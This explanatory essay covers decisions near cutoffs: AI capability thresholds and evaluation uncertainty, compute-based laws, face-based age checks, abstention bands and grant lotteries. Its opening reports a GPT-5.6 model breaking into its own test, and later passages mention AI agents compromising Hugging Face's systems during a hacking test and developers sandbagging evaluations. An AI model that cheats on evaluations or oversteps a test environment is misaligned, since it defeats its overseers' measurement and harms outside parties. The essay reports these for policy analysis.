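Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving the attempts out widens the interval so much because it removes some of the most informative tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. If a company had set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether the model crossed it. None of the rules is obviously correct, because a model that breaks into its own test hasn't shown that it can do the coding task but has shown something a safety team would want to know.

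A wide interval does little harm when all of it is on one side of the threshold. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes, but still judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. That judgment makes sense if even a six-hour horizon is well below the dangerous level.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had to make a close judgment about whether the model could give people meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model could, but released it under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

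Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the lower standard only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic therefore treated a model just below the threshold, or one it couldn't place with confidence, the same as a model above it. It had been able to clear its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for the lower standard. It also released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which shares a system card with Opus 4, under that standard.

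The stricter package included filters on weapons questions and more than 100 security measures to stop anyone from stealing the model. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers, so a thief would need a long time to copy out the model's large files. Anthropic accepted that the filters might block some legitimate questions, and said it might loosen the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

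The formula from content moderation, which sets a cutoff by comparing the harm of each kind of error, supports this choice. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 19 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, the company should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%. Waiting for proof means using a much higher cutoff. Anthropic also said it wanted to develop and test the safeguards before it needed them.

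OpenAI reasoned similarly about biology in 2025, treating one of its models as High without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The quotation comes from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents.

### OpenAI's close calls in 2026

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity was the threshold with the largest consequences in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It took these precautions more than three weeks before it concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, that Astra had reached Critical.

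OpenAI based that finding partly on trials in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

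Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, got a less clear result. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's card describes success against one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that two systems are not "many", but OpenAI read its definition cautiously. It released the model two days later with restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work.

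OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also took the precaution of pausing some training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. These delays were partly a response to a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

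AI self-improvement was a closer call. All three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, were below High, as was GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41) on the test of research bugs, which OpenAI described as below its guide score. The card's discussion of the result doesn't give that guide score, so readers can't tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or several. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the standard error is about 6.5 points.

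In November OpenAI released two more models together, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and judged that only Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting this about Astra, but he doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks that followed would be enough when they mattered most.

GPT-6 Astra came closest to Critical in biology on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells, of a kind used in gene therapy, would assemble. It scored 0.528 against a guide score of 0.600. The test had 1,100 sequences to predict, which makes the standard error only about 0.02, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The guide score is much less certain than the model's score. OpenAI based it on advice from experts inside and outside the company, and calls it preliminary.

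### Training compute as a gate

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a different measure, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

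Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 4 trillion tokens of text takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Using about 4% more text would push the total over the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the true figure could therefore be on the other side of the threshold from the reported one, even if the developer followed the estimation rules. Few training runs would fall in such a narrow range by chance, because they differ in size by factors of thousands. But developers can choose how much compute to use, and some may deliberately stop just below the threshold.

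The EU's cutoff is also somewhat flexible. A developer whose model is above the cutoff can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

US states have set their thresholds ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, as does the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025.

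Measuring training compute avoids most of the errors in capability tests. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can work out the total before training starts. The figure doesn't depend on prompts, scaffolding or refusals, and a model can't lower it by sandbagging.

Training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Better training methods and data produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from a larger one's answers. A modest model trained on genetic sequences might be more useful for designing a pathogen than a huge one trained on web pages. Developers can also add ability after training, for example with scaffolding, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Compute doesn't reflect safeguards either. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos took the same training compute, but Fable blocks far more.

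A fixed compute cutoff also becomes less accurate over time. Better methods will let developers build dangerous models with too little compute to reach the cutoff, and as chips get cheaper, more harmless models will exceed it. These errors are tolerable if the cutoff only decides which developers must test their models and explain their safeguards. In that case, a false positive means some extra paperwork, but a false negative lets a dangerous model escape scrutiny, which is a reason to set the cutoff low.

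The laws work partly in this way, and the companies' own frameworks supply the next step. GovAI describes those frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

### Whether the lines should be fixed

Setting a capability threshold early means a company decides before it has a finished model to sell and rivals to beat. Outsiders can then check whether the company followed it. OpenAI published its definition of Critical long before Astra existed, which made it harder to release the model as if nothing had changed.

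A promise like this lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, stressed that such plans were voluntary in the United States, and nine months later Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Supporters of fixed thresholds can reply that this change was public. If a company judges each model afresh, its standards can slip without outsiders noticing.

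Critics also object that a fixed line encourages a company to do nothing about a model just below it. GPT-6 Astra was below High for self-improvement in September, and a successor was above it in November. A company that started work on safeguards only after crossing the line would have had very little time. Two possible remedies are lower alert thresholds, like Google DeepMind's, and early use of safeguards, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. Some models will also score close to an alert threshold, but a false alarm there leads only to some extra testing.

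Strategic measurement is harder to prevent. A developer that wants a low score can test with weak scaffolding, count refusals as failures and stop looking for better prompts, and each choice can look reasonable. It would help to publish the scoring rule before the test and to use outside testers who are free to report what they find. METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

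A threshold can also be set in the wrong place or defined too vaguely to check. After OpenAI revised its definitions in April 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warned that AI might greatly help human hackers well before it could automate their work.

Making the definitions more exact would only partly solve this. A numerical score is easy to check, but a developer can influence it by choosing the test conditions. A written description such as "many hardened systems" is closer to the danger people care about, but someone has to interpret it. The best compromise is probably to keep the written description and require the developer to show that a model is clearly below the threshold it describes. Uncertainty then counts in favour of safeguards, and a developer gains less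 from weak testing because a poor test can't show that a model is clearly below the threshold. The developer would still decide what counts as "clearly", unless the law assigns that decision to someone else.

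## Age checks and other abstention bands around a cutoff

AI developers sometimes apply stricter safeguards to a model because they can't tell whether it has reached a threshold. Services that check ages face similar uncertainty about millions of people. Software can estimate a person's age from a photograph, but the estimate is often off by several years. A website for adults can therefore rely on the estimate only for people who look clearly older than 18, and ask everyone else for other proof, such as an identity document.

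The age estimates that lead to another check form an abstention band, like the low-confidence scores that send Texas essays to human readers. The second check in Claude's safety filters works similarly.

### How far face-based age estimates miss

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested six companies' age-estimation software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.3 years for one company's software on arrest photographs to 5.1 years for two others on border webcam photographs.

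The error in an age estimate is partly random from picture to picture and partly consistent for each person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself daily since 2000. On 1,991 of his pictures, all six programs nearly always overestimated his age, often by around five years, and their estimates also varied from day to day. A second photograph can correct a random error, but not the consistent error for someone who looks older than they are.

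British shops that sell alcohol often follow a policy called Challenge 25, under which staff ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are at least 18. Hanaoka and colleagues applied the same idea to software, with several different challenge ages. The table shows the results for software from three of the six companies, tested on immigration office photographs. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17 and give less weight to the youngest, while those for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

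| Estimated age needed to pass | Incode: minors accepted | Incode: adults asked for proof | Yoti: minors accepted | Yoti: adults asked for proof | Neurotechnology: minors accepted | Neurotechnology: adults asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.2% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 45.2% | 4.0% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 18.4% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 6.6% | 20.9% |
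| 31 | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.3% | 19.9% | 1.6% | 30.8% |

A wider buffer can make up for less accurate software, but more adults then have to prove their age. With a challenge age of 31, Neurotechnology's software accepted slightly more minors than Incode's did at 25, and it required proof of age from more than twice as many adults.

Young adults bear most of this burden. At a challenge age of 25, the six programs accepted only 6% to 38% of 18-year-olds, so most people of that age would need another proof of age every time. Minors near 18 were also more likely to get through than younger ones. The programs accepted 5% to 35% of 17-year-olds, compared with 1% to 20% of 14-year-olds.

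In the 15 May 2026 update to NIST's ongoing software tests, the lowest Challenge-25 false positive rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This is not clearly better than Incode's 1.2% from 2024, though the two averages may not cover the same groups.

### Australia's trial at the age of 16

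Estimating whether someone is 16 is harder in practice than running Challenge 25, because a service can't demand that a 16-year-old look 23. Before Australia introduced its under-16 rule for social media, its government paid for a trial, mostly on school pupils. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives the results for six providers with the cutoff at exactly 16:

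| True age | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

These averages make the technology look better than it is, because they leave out two providers that did consistently badly at this cutoff. Refusal rates for 16- and 17-year-olds are also lower in the trial's text (8.5% and 2.6%) than in its table (13.9% and 8.7%).

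Random error alone can't explain these results. If the estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, fewer than half of 15-year-olds would pass. The errors had a standard deviation of about three years, so a 73% pass rate implies that the software estimated the typical 15-year-old's age at nearly 18, more than two years too high. The software systematically overestimated teenagers' ages, and a buffer has to cover that bias as well as the random error.

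The trial puts the doubtful zone at two to three years on either side of the cutoff, and suggests that a 16+ service require an estimate of at least 19. That looks too low for the average provider, because about a third of 15-year-olds would still get an estimate of 19 or more if the errors follow a normal curve. The choice of 19 seems to rest on how rarely the software refused people who really were that old, which is weak evidence of how many children it would let in. The best systems had average errors of only 1.3 to 1.5 years. If their estimates were unbiased, requiring an estimate of at least 19 would let through about 2% of 15-year-olds.

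The Age Check Certification Scheme describes a service for over-18s that accepts anyone whose estimated age is 21 or more, refuses anyone whose estimate is under 15 and uses another check for those in between. The scheme doesn't claim that a face scan can enforce an exact age.

### What happened under the under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report from the country's online safety regulator, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, though many children had more than one. In a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. But between 64% and 69% of the children who had been on Facebook, Instagram,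 Snapchat or TikTok still had their accounts.

Some platforms used face scans on users close to the cutoff age of 16, where the scans work worst. At least one platform told users who had given an age under 16 that they could take an age check if they had entered the wrong age. eSafety points out that platforms offering face scans to self-declared 14- and 15-year-olds would have known that many were likely to pass by mistake.

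Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five. Suppose a 15-year-old has a 20% chance of passing each time, independently. The chance of passing at least once is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Real attempts share some of their error, so the increase is smaller in practice, but extra attempts never lower the child's chance of passing. If a platform still suspects that a user is underage, eSafety wants it to move on to a stronger check, such as a bank record or an identity document.

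Platforms had not checked the ages of most children who kept their accounts, so those children never received a doubtful age estimate. Among parents whose child still had an account, 67% said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a summer test in which people opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of ten platforms never asked for proof. *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the rule took effect, though the law bans accounts rather than all use. In October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

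Australia's experience so far is weak evidence for or against abstention bands, because a more accurate face scan or a better buffer would have made little difference to children who never had to take a scan.

### How ChatGPT treats uncertain users

OpenAI estimates age from behaviour instead of faces. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's model considers how old an account is, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. If the model estimates that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. It applies the same limits when the model isn't confident or lacks information.

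Users whose age is uncertain therefore get a provisional outcome, which they can change by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. This protects teenagers who look like adults to the model only if their scores fall in the uncertain band. The caution also inconveniences adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT had put adults in teen mode, and that many of them minded handing over more personal details to get out.

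An age prediction model can also classify an adult correctly for months and then misclassify them as a teen. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated prediction can move an account into the teen version even if its owner has been using the adult one. Verifying the owner's age ends this risk, because OpenAI then stops running predictions on the account.

The second check may have its own cutoff. OpenAI receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, so a selfie can apparently produce another estimate. An 18-year-old with a young face might then need an identity document, which doesn't depend on how old they look or how they use ChatGPT.

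### How many errors a band removes

In the example with 100,000 applicants, the cutoff is 600 and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 1,930 people get the wrong outcome. Suppose the institution sends everyone with a reported score between 590 and 610 to a reviewer who is always right. The density at the cutoff is 0.00242 per point, so a band 20 points wide holds about 4.8% of applicants. If the band extends k standard deviations of error on each side,

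share sent to review ≈ 2 × k × σ × f(c)

For an automatic decision to be wrong now, the error must carry the score over the cutoff and also past the far edge of the band. An applicant with a true score of 597 wrongly passes only if the error is more than 13 points, three to reach the cutoff and ten to clear the band. For someone d points from the cutoff, the chance is Q(k + d/σ), where Q(k) is the share of a standard normal curve above k. Adding up these chances over all distances on both sides gives

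automatic flip rate ≈ 2 × f(c) × ∫ Q(k + d/σ) dd = 2 × f(c) × σ × [φ(k) − k × Q(k)]

where the integral runs from d = 0 upwards and φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k. With no band, k is zero and the formula becomes the familiar 0.80 × f(c) × σ. Dividing one by the other gives the share of wrong outcomes that remain:

share remaining = [φ(k) − k × Q(k)] ÷ φ(0)

For a band of one standard deviation on each side, that is (0.242 − 0.159) ÷ 0.399, or about 21%.

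| Band on each side of 600 | Sent to review | Wrong automatic outcomes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,930 | 100% |
| 5 points (half a standard deviation) | 2,420 (2.4%) | 960 | 50% |
| 10 points (one) | 4,840 (4.8%) | 400 | 21% |
| 20 points (two) | 9,680 (9.7%) | 40 | 2% |

The first 4,840 reviews prevent about 1,530 mistakes, or one for every three reviews. The next 4,840 prevent only about 360, or one for every 13.

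The formula assumes that errors follow a normal curve, centre on zero and have the same spread for everyone. The 2% figure depends most on the normal curve, because it counts only errors of more than 20 points. Many real scoring systems make large errors more often than a normal curve predicts. The errors in Australia's age estimates also weren't centred on zero.

A band holds few cases here because the scoring error is only a tenth as large as the spread of scores. Age estimates for teenagers are much less precise. If their error has a standard deviation of three years, a band from 13 to 19 would hold about 10% of users when ages are spread evenly from 13 to 72. It would hold more than half when ages are spread evenly from 13 to 20, so the face scan would decide few cases.

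### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a mistake carries a loss of 1, a review a loss of d, and a correct automatic decision no loss. If a case has probability p of belonging above the cutoff, the better of the two automatic decisions is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Chow's rule is to abstain when that smaller probability is greater than d.

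If a mistake is ten times as bad as a review, the system should abstain on probabilities between 10% and 90%. If a mistake is at most twice as bad as a review, the system should never abstain, because even a coin flip would be no worse on average than a review. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the band is not centered on 50%, like the one from 50% to 87.5% in the content moderation example.

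The rule also sets the width of the band for the applicants. An automatic decision on a reported score of exactly 590 or 610 has about a 16% chance of being wrong, so a ten-point band is right if a mistake costs about six times as much as a review. At 20 points the chance is about 2.3%, so a 20-point band makes sense only if a mistake costs about 44 times as much as a review.

### Abstaining where models disagree

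Chow's rule needs an accurate probability, and one model's confident score gives no warning that equally good models disagree.

Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, propose comparing many versions of a model. They trained about 100 versions, each on a different resample of the training data, and measured "self-consistency", the chance that two versions make the same decision about a person. In COMPAS, a widely studied set of American criminal records, nearly all the versions agreed about some defendants but split about evenly on others, so the decisions about that second group were close to random.

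Their system takes a majority vote among the versions but abstains when self-consistency is below 75%, which happens when the minority is larger than about 15%. On most of the standard datasets they tested, differences in error rates between demographic groups became small once they accounted for this arbitrariness, even though they used no method designed to make the models fairer. But these error rates exclude the people on whom the system abstains, and if it abstains more often for one group, members of that group will more often have to wait for a decision.

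The two rules can send different people to review. Suppose the cutoff is 50% and a review counts as a quarter as bad as a mistake, so Chow's rule abstains between 25% and 75%. If every version of a model gives a defendant a 52% risk, Chow's rule calls for a review, but the rule based on disagreement between versions does not, because they all put the defendant above the cutoff. If half the versions give 20% and half give 80%, the disagreement rule calls for a review, but Chow's rule does not when applied to any single version. Chow's rule also calls for a review if it is applied to the average of their scores, which is 50%.

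Abstaining when models disagree prevents flips between them more directly, while Chow's rule is better suited to preventing mistakes, including those that all the versions share. An organisation that buys its scores from a vendor may only be able to use Chow's rule, since it can't retrain the model 100 times.

### Edges, reviewers and delay

One drawback of a band is that it replaces one cutoff with two. An applicant with a reported score of 589 is rejected automatically, while one with 590 gets a review. If the institution scored everyone twice, about 5,200 people would be treated differently the second time under a ten-point band, compared with about 2,730 under a single cutoff. But only about 240 of those 5,200 would pass automatically in one run and fail automatically in the other. The remaining 5,000 or so would get a human review in one run and an automatic decision in the other. Narrowly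 missing a review still matters to an applicant, but much less than getting the opposite result.

The assumption that reviewers are perfect is harder to defend. Suppose a reviewer's errors are as large as the machine's but independent of them, and the institution averages the two scores. About 1,000 of the 4,840 reviewed applicants would still get the wrong outcome, down from 1,530. Total mistakes would fall from 1,930 to about 1,400, a little over a quarter, whereas perfect reviewers would cut them by 79%. Scoring all 100,000 applicants a second time would take about 20 times as much work as reviewing only the band, and would lower the total only slightly further, to about 1,360.

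Even that benefit disappears if reviewers simply follow the machine, as inspectors found some British police officers doing with face matches. Hiding the machine's score from reviewers helps. An institution can also mix some clear cases into the queue so reviewers don't assume every file is a close call.

Review also takes time, and the delay can do harm. A university may fill its places while a borderline applicant waits, and a patient may get sicker. An institution can limit this harm by setting a deadline and choosing in advance what happens until then. The interim outcome should be the one that does less damage if it is wrong. ChatGPT, for example, leaves an account open with teen protections while its owner verifies their age.

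### Placing a limited number of reviews

Many organisations have too few reviewers to use the ideal band. If the admissions office in the example could review only 2,000 applicants, it could cover those within about four points of the cutoff, which would prevent around 840 mistakes. Reviewing 2,000 applicants at random would prevent about 40.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study how to place the two edges of a band under a fixed review budget. If probabilities are calibrated and all mistakes matter equally, reviewing the cases closest to 50% prevents the most mistakes, however the other scores are distributed. Chow's rule would add cases to the band in this same order if the penalty for each review were gradually lowered.

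The best band depends on the organisation's goal. Many developers use the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted cases that are correct with the share of correct cases that the system accepts. The cutoff that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so it is at most 50%, and the most useful reviews needn't be centred on 50%. Muric and Minton's main formula counts only the correct cases that the system accepts, so a system could maximise it by accepting everyone. Counting all correct decisions, an alternative they mention, avoids this problem.

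They simulated 10,000 cases at a time with 900 combinations of edges. When most scores were near 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of cases allowed an F1 score of about 0.93, and each further review helped less. On scores from their own software for matching duplicate records, the estimated F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed, because the software was very confident about most pairs.

Muric and Minton calculated the second result from the scores because they had no correct answers to check the scores against. If the software's confidence scores were too high, the true F1 would be lower. They also assume that reviewers never make mistakes. The results are a reasonable guide to which cases to review, but probably overstate how much the reviews would achieve.

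### When one band doesn't suit every group

The same band protects a group less if its scores have larger errors. Suppose the errors in one group's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, and the density at the cutoff is the same. Without a band, 3.9% of the group get the wrong outcome, twice the rate for everyone else. A ten-point band is half a standard deviation wide for this group, and it leaves 1.9% of them with wrong automatic outcomes, compared with 0.4% of everyone else. The band lowers both rates and narrows the gap in percentage points, but it raises the ratio between them from two to almost five.

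NIST's results show that the same buffer can be much less effective at stopping minors in some groups than in others. With a challenge age of 25, Yoti's software accepted 0.3% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe and 19% of girls of the same age and region. Neurotechnology's accepted 6% of 17-year-old boys from Eastern Europe and 84% of those from West Africa. A service could set its buffer to suit the group with the largest errors, but it would then have to ask many more people in other groups for proof of age.

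Abstention can also lower a group's accuracy on the cases a model still decides. Erik Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models on five image and text datasets. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy, but it often widened the gaps between groups and lowered accuracy for some of them.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of Group A and 40% of Group B correctly, and its margin, meaning how strongly it favours the right answer over the wrong one, is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. If the model abstains whenever the margin is within one standard deviation of zero, its accuracy on the remaining cases rises to 98% for Group A but falls to 32% for Group B. The model is wrong about most of Group B, and wrong even more often when it is confident, so abstaining removes the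 cases where it was more accurate. If its accuracy for Group B had started at 60%, abstaining would have raised it to 68%.

Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved the results for every group when they first trained models to reach similar accuracy across groups. Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, keep the existing model and choose which cases to leave undecided so that no group's accuracy falls below its original level. They then train a second model to apply the same choices to new cases. Both approaches need data on group membership during training, and reviewers still have to handle the undecided cases well.

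### Turnitin's withheld percentages

A system can also abstain by withholding a number. Turnitin's software, which many universities use to check students' work, estimates the percentage of an essay's text that AI wrote. The company found that false positives were more common at low percentages. Since July 2024, the software has shown an asterisk instead of a number for results from 1% to 19%, with no passages highlighted. It still shows the number for results of 0% and of 20% or more.

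The asterisk is a clear improvement because it keeps a teacher from treating a 7% result as a precise measurement. But no second check follows, and a teacher can still read the asterisk as a hint that the student used AI. The band also has its own cutoff at 20%. In a 1,000-word essay, reclassifying one 20-word sentence moves the result by two percentage points, enough to turn an 18% result, shown as an asterisk, into a reported 20% with highlighted passages.

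## Lotteries for cases near the cutoff

A partial lottery decides clear cases by score and cases near the cutoff by random draw. An institution can use one when a second check cannot tell the doubtful cases apart. If two grant proposals look equally good to a panel of experts, for example, another reading mostly adds another opinion, but the funder may still have to choose between them. Much of the practical experience with partial lotteries comes from research funders.

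### How the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, first tried a lottery in a fellowship scheme for junior researchers. It extended the option to all its schemes in 2021, according to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*.

Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 9 and see one another's votes only after everyone has voted. A ranking by average score would ignore the fact that some members are stricter than others, and that members with a conflict of interest don't vote. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the statistical model that replaces the average. It treats each score as a sum:

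score = overall average + quality of the proposal + generosity of the panel member + random error

The model uses all the scores to estimate the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is at least as good. Suppose A has a 90% chance of being better than B and a 95% chance of being better than C, while B has a 55% chance of being better than C. The expected ranks are 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.15 for A, 1 + 0.90 + 0.45 = 2.35 for B, and 1 + 0.95 + 0.55 = 2.50 for C. B and C are almost tied, but a list of first, second and third would not show this.

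If there is money for ten grants, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the tenth-ranked proposal. The model also gives each proposal a range of ranks with a 50% probability of containing its true rank. The SNSF funds a proposal if its whole range is better than the line and rejects it if the whole range is worse. If the range includes the line, the proposal can go into the draw.

A 50% range is narrow, so a proposal just outside the draw still has about a 25% chance of belonging on the other side of the cutoff. Heyard and colleagues call the width a political choice, made to keep the lottery groups small. If the errors are roughly normal, the more usual 95% range is about three times as wide (1.96 standard deviations each way instead of 0.67) and would send about three times as many proposals to the draw.

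Under this method, three of the five panels in a February 2020 fellowship round would have needed no lottery. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have had four proposals competing for two grants. The draws would have involved eight of the 79 proposals that the panels discussed.

### How often the SNSF uses the draw

CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), an external review for the SNSF, found that on average 6% of submitted proposals entered a draw, ranging from 0% to 12% across schemes. Several panel members thought 5% to 10% would be suitable but believed the actual share could be 25% to 33%.

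They may have been remembering particular panels. In one fellowship panel, 57% of the proposals had average scores within half a point of the funding line, and 29% of the discussed proposals went into the draw. In a panel for larger project grants, only 12% of the proposals were that close, and 1% went into the draw. The number of doubtful cases depends on how many proposals score near the line, as the flip formula would suggest.

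The SNSF's method rarely changes the outcome for clear cases. Ranking by simple averages would also have funded nearly all the proposals that the SNSF funded outright. The main difference is for the 8.2% of proposals that entered the draw. Ranking by averages would have funded some of these outright (3.3% of all proposals), rejected others (3.7%), and left the rest (1.2%) tied at the cutoff.

One panel member told the evaluators that without a lottery "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". Another objected that six or seven proposals could overlap statistically even though there was a big difference between the better and worse halves. That is a good objection to equal odds, since a draw among seven gives the best no advantage over the worst. The committee can also avoid a draw by funding none of the tied group, according to SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*.

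### What other funders have tried

Some funders leave more to chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces the current use of grant lotteries to the Health Research Council of New Zealand in 2013. Its reviewers answer yes or no to whether the research could be transformative and whether it is exploratory but viable. A proposal enters the draw if most reviewers answer yes to both, according to the talk *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*.

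Horizons reports that Austria's 1000 Ideas programme picks twelve projects by review and another twelve by lot from the remaining high-quality applications. In its "Experiment!" scheme, the Volkswagen Foundation first selected some applications, then drew the same number by lot from all eligible applications, including those already selected. It hoped to reduce bias and give more women and early-career researchers a chance.

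The evidence that funding cutoffs are unreliable is stronger than the evidence that lotteries pick better research. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis that simulated different sets of reviewers for 2,705 applications. It found that 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out. That figure includes grants that lost under only one of the many simulated panels, but only 9% of all applications won funding every time.

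American stimulus money let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that fell below its usual funding cutoff. These grants had about the same citation impact per dollar as 458 grants above the cutoff, though this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

Wang also tested whether scores are useful below the cutoff, using 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted a few more, choosing those with the highest average scores would have yielded better-cited papers than a lottery among all the rejected ones. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did would have been little better than a lottery. A draw among everyone below the cutoff therefore discards useful information. The result is weaker evidence against the SNSF's narrow draws, because Wang's lottery also included papers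 far below the cutoff.

### Why a funder might randomize

Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder trusts its own probabilities, a lottery can't improve the expected quality of what it funds. A lottery's expected value is an average over the selections it might produce, so it can't be higher than the expected value of the best one. If one proposal has a 52% chance of deserving the last grant and its rival has a 48% chance, funding the first is slightly better than tossing a coin.

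One argument for randomizing is that funders often have no probabilities they can trust. A funder may know only a range for each proposal, such as its lowest and highest score. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one. A funder who chooses one directly might pick the worse proposal, leaving the better one no chance of getting the only grant. A coin toss guarantees the better proposal a 50% chance, whichever it is.

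Their method, MERIT, extends this idea to thousands of proposals. It sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range is higher, which can happen in an equal draw among all proposals above a minimum standard.

Whether to use MERIT depends on how much a funder should worry about the worst case. In simulations based on the SNSF's statistical model, MERIT found about the same share of the top proposals as the SNSF's lottery and a strict ranking by the model. Because MERIT optimises the worst-case measure, it was expected to do better there, and it beat the SNSF's lottery by up to 19 percentage points.

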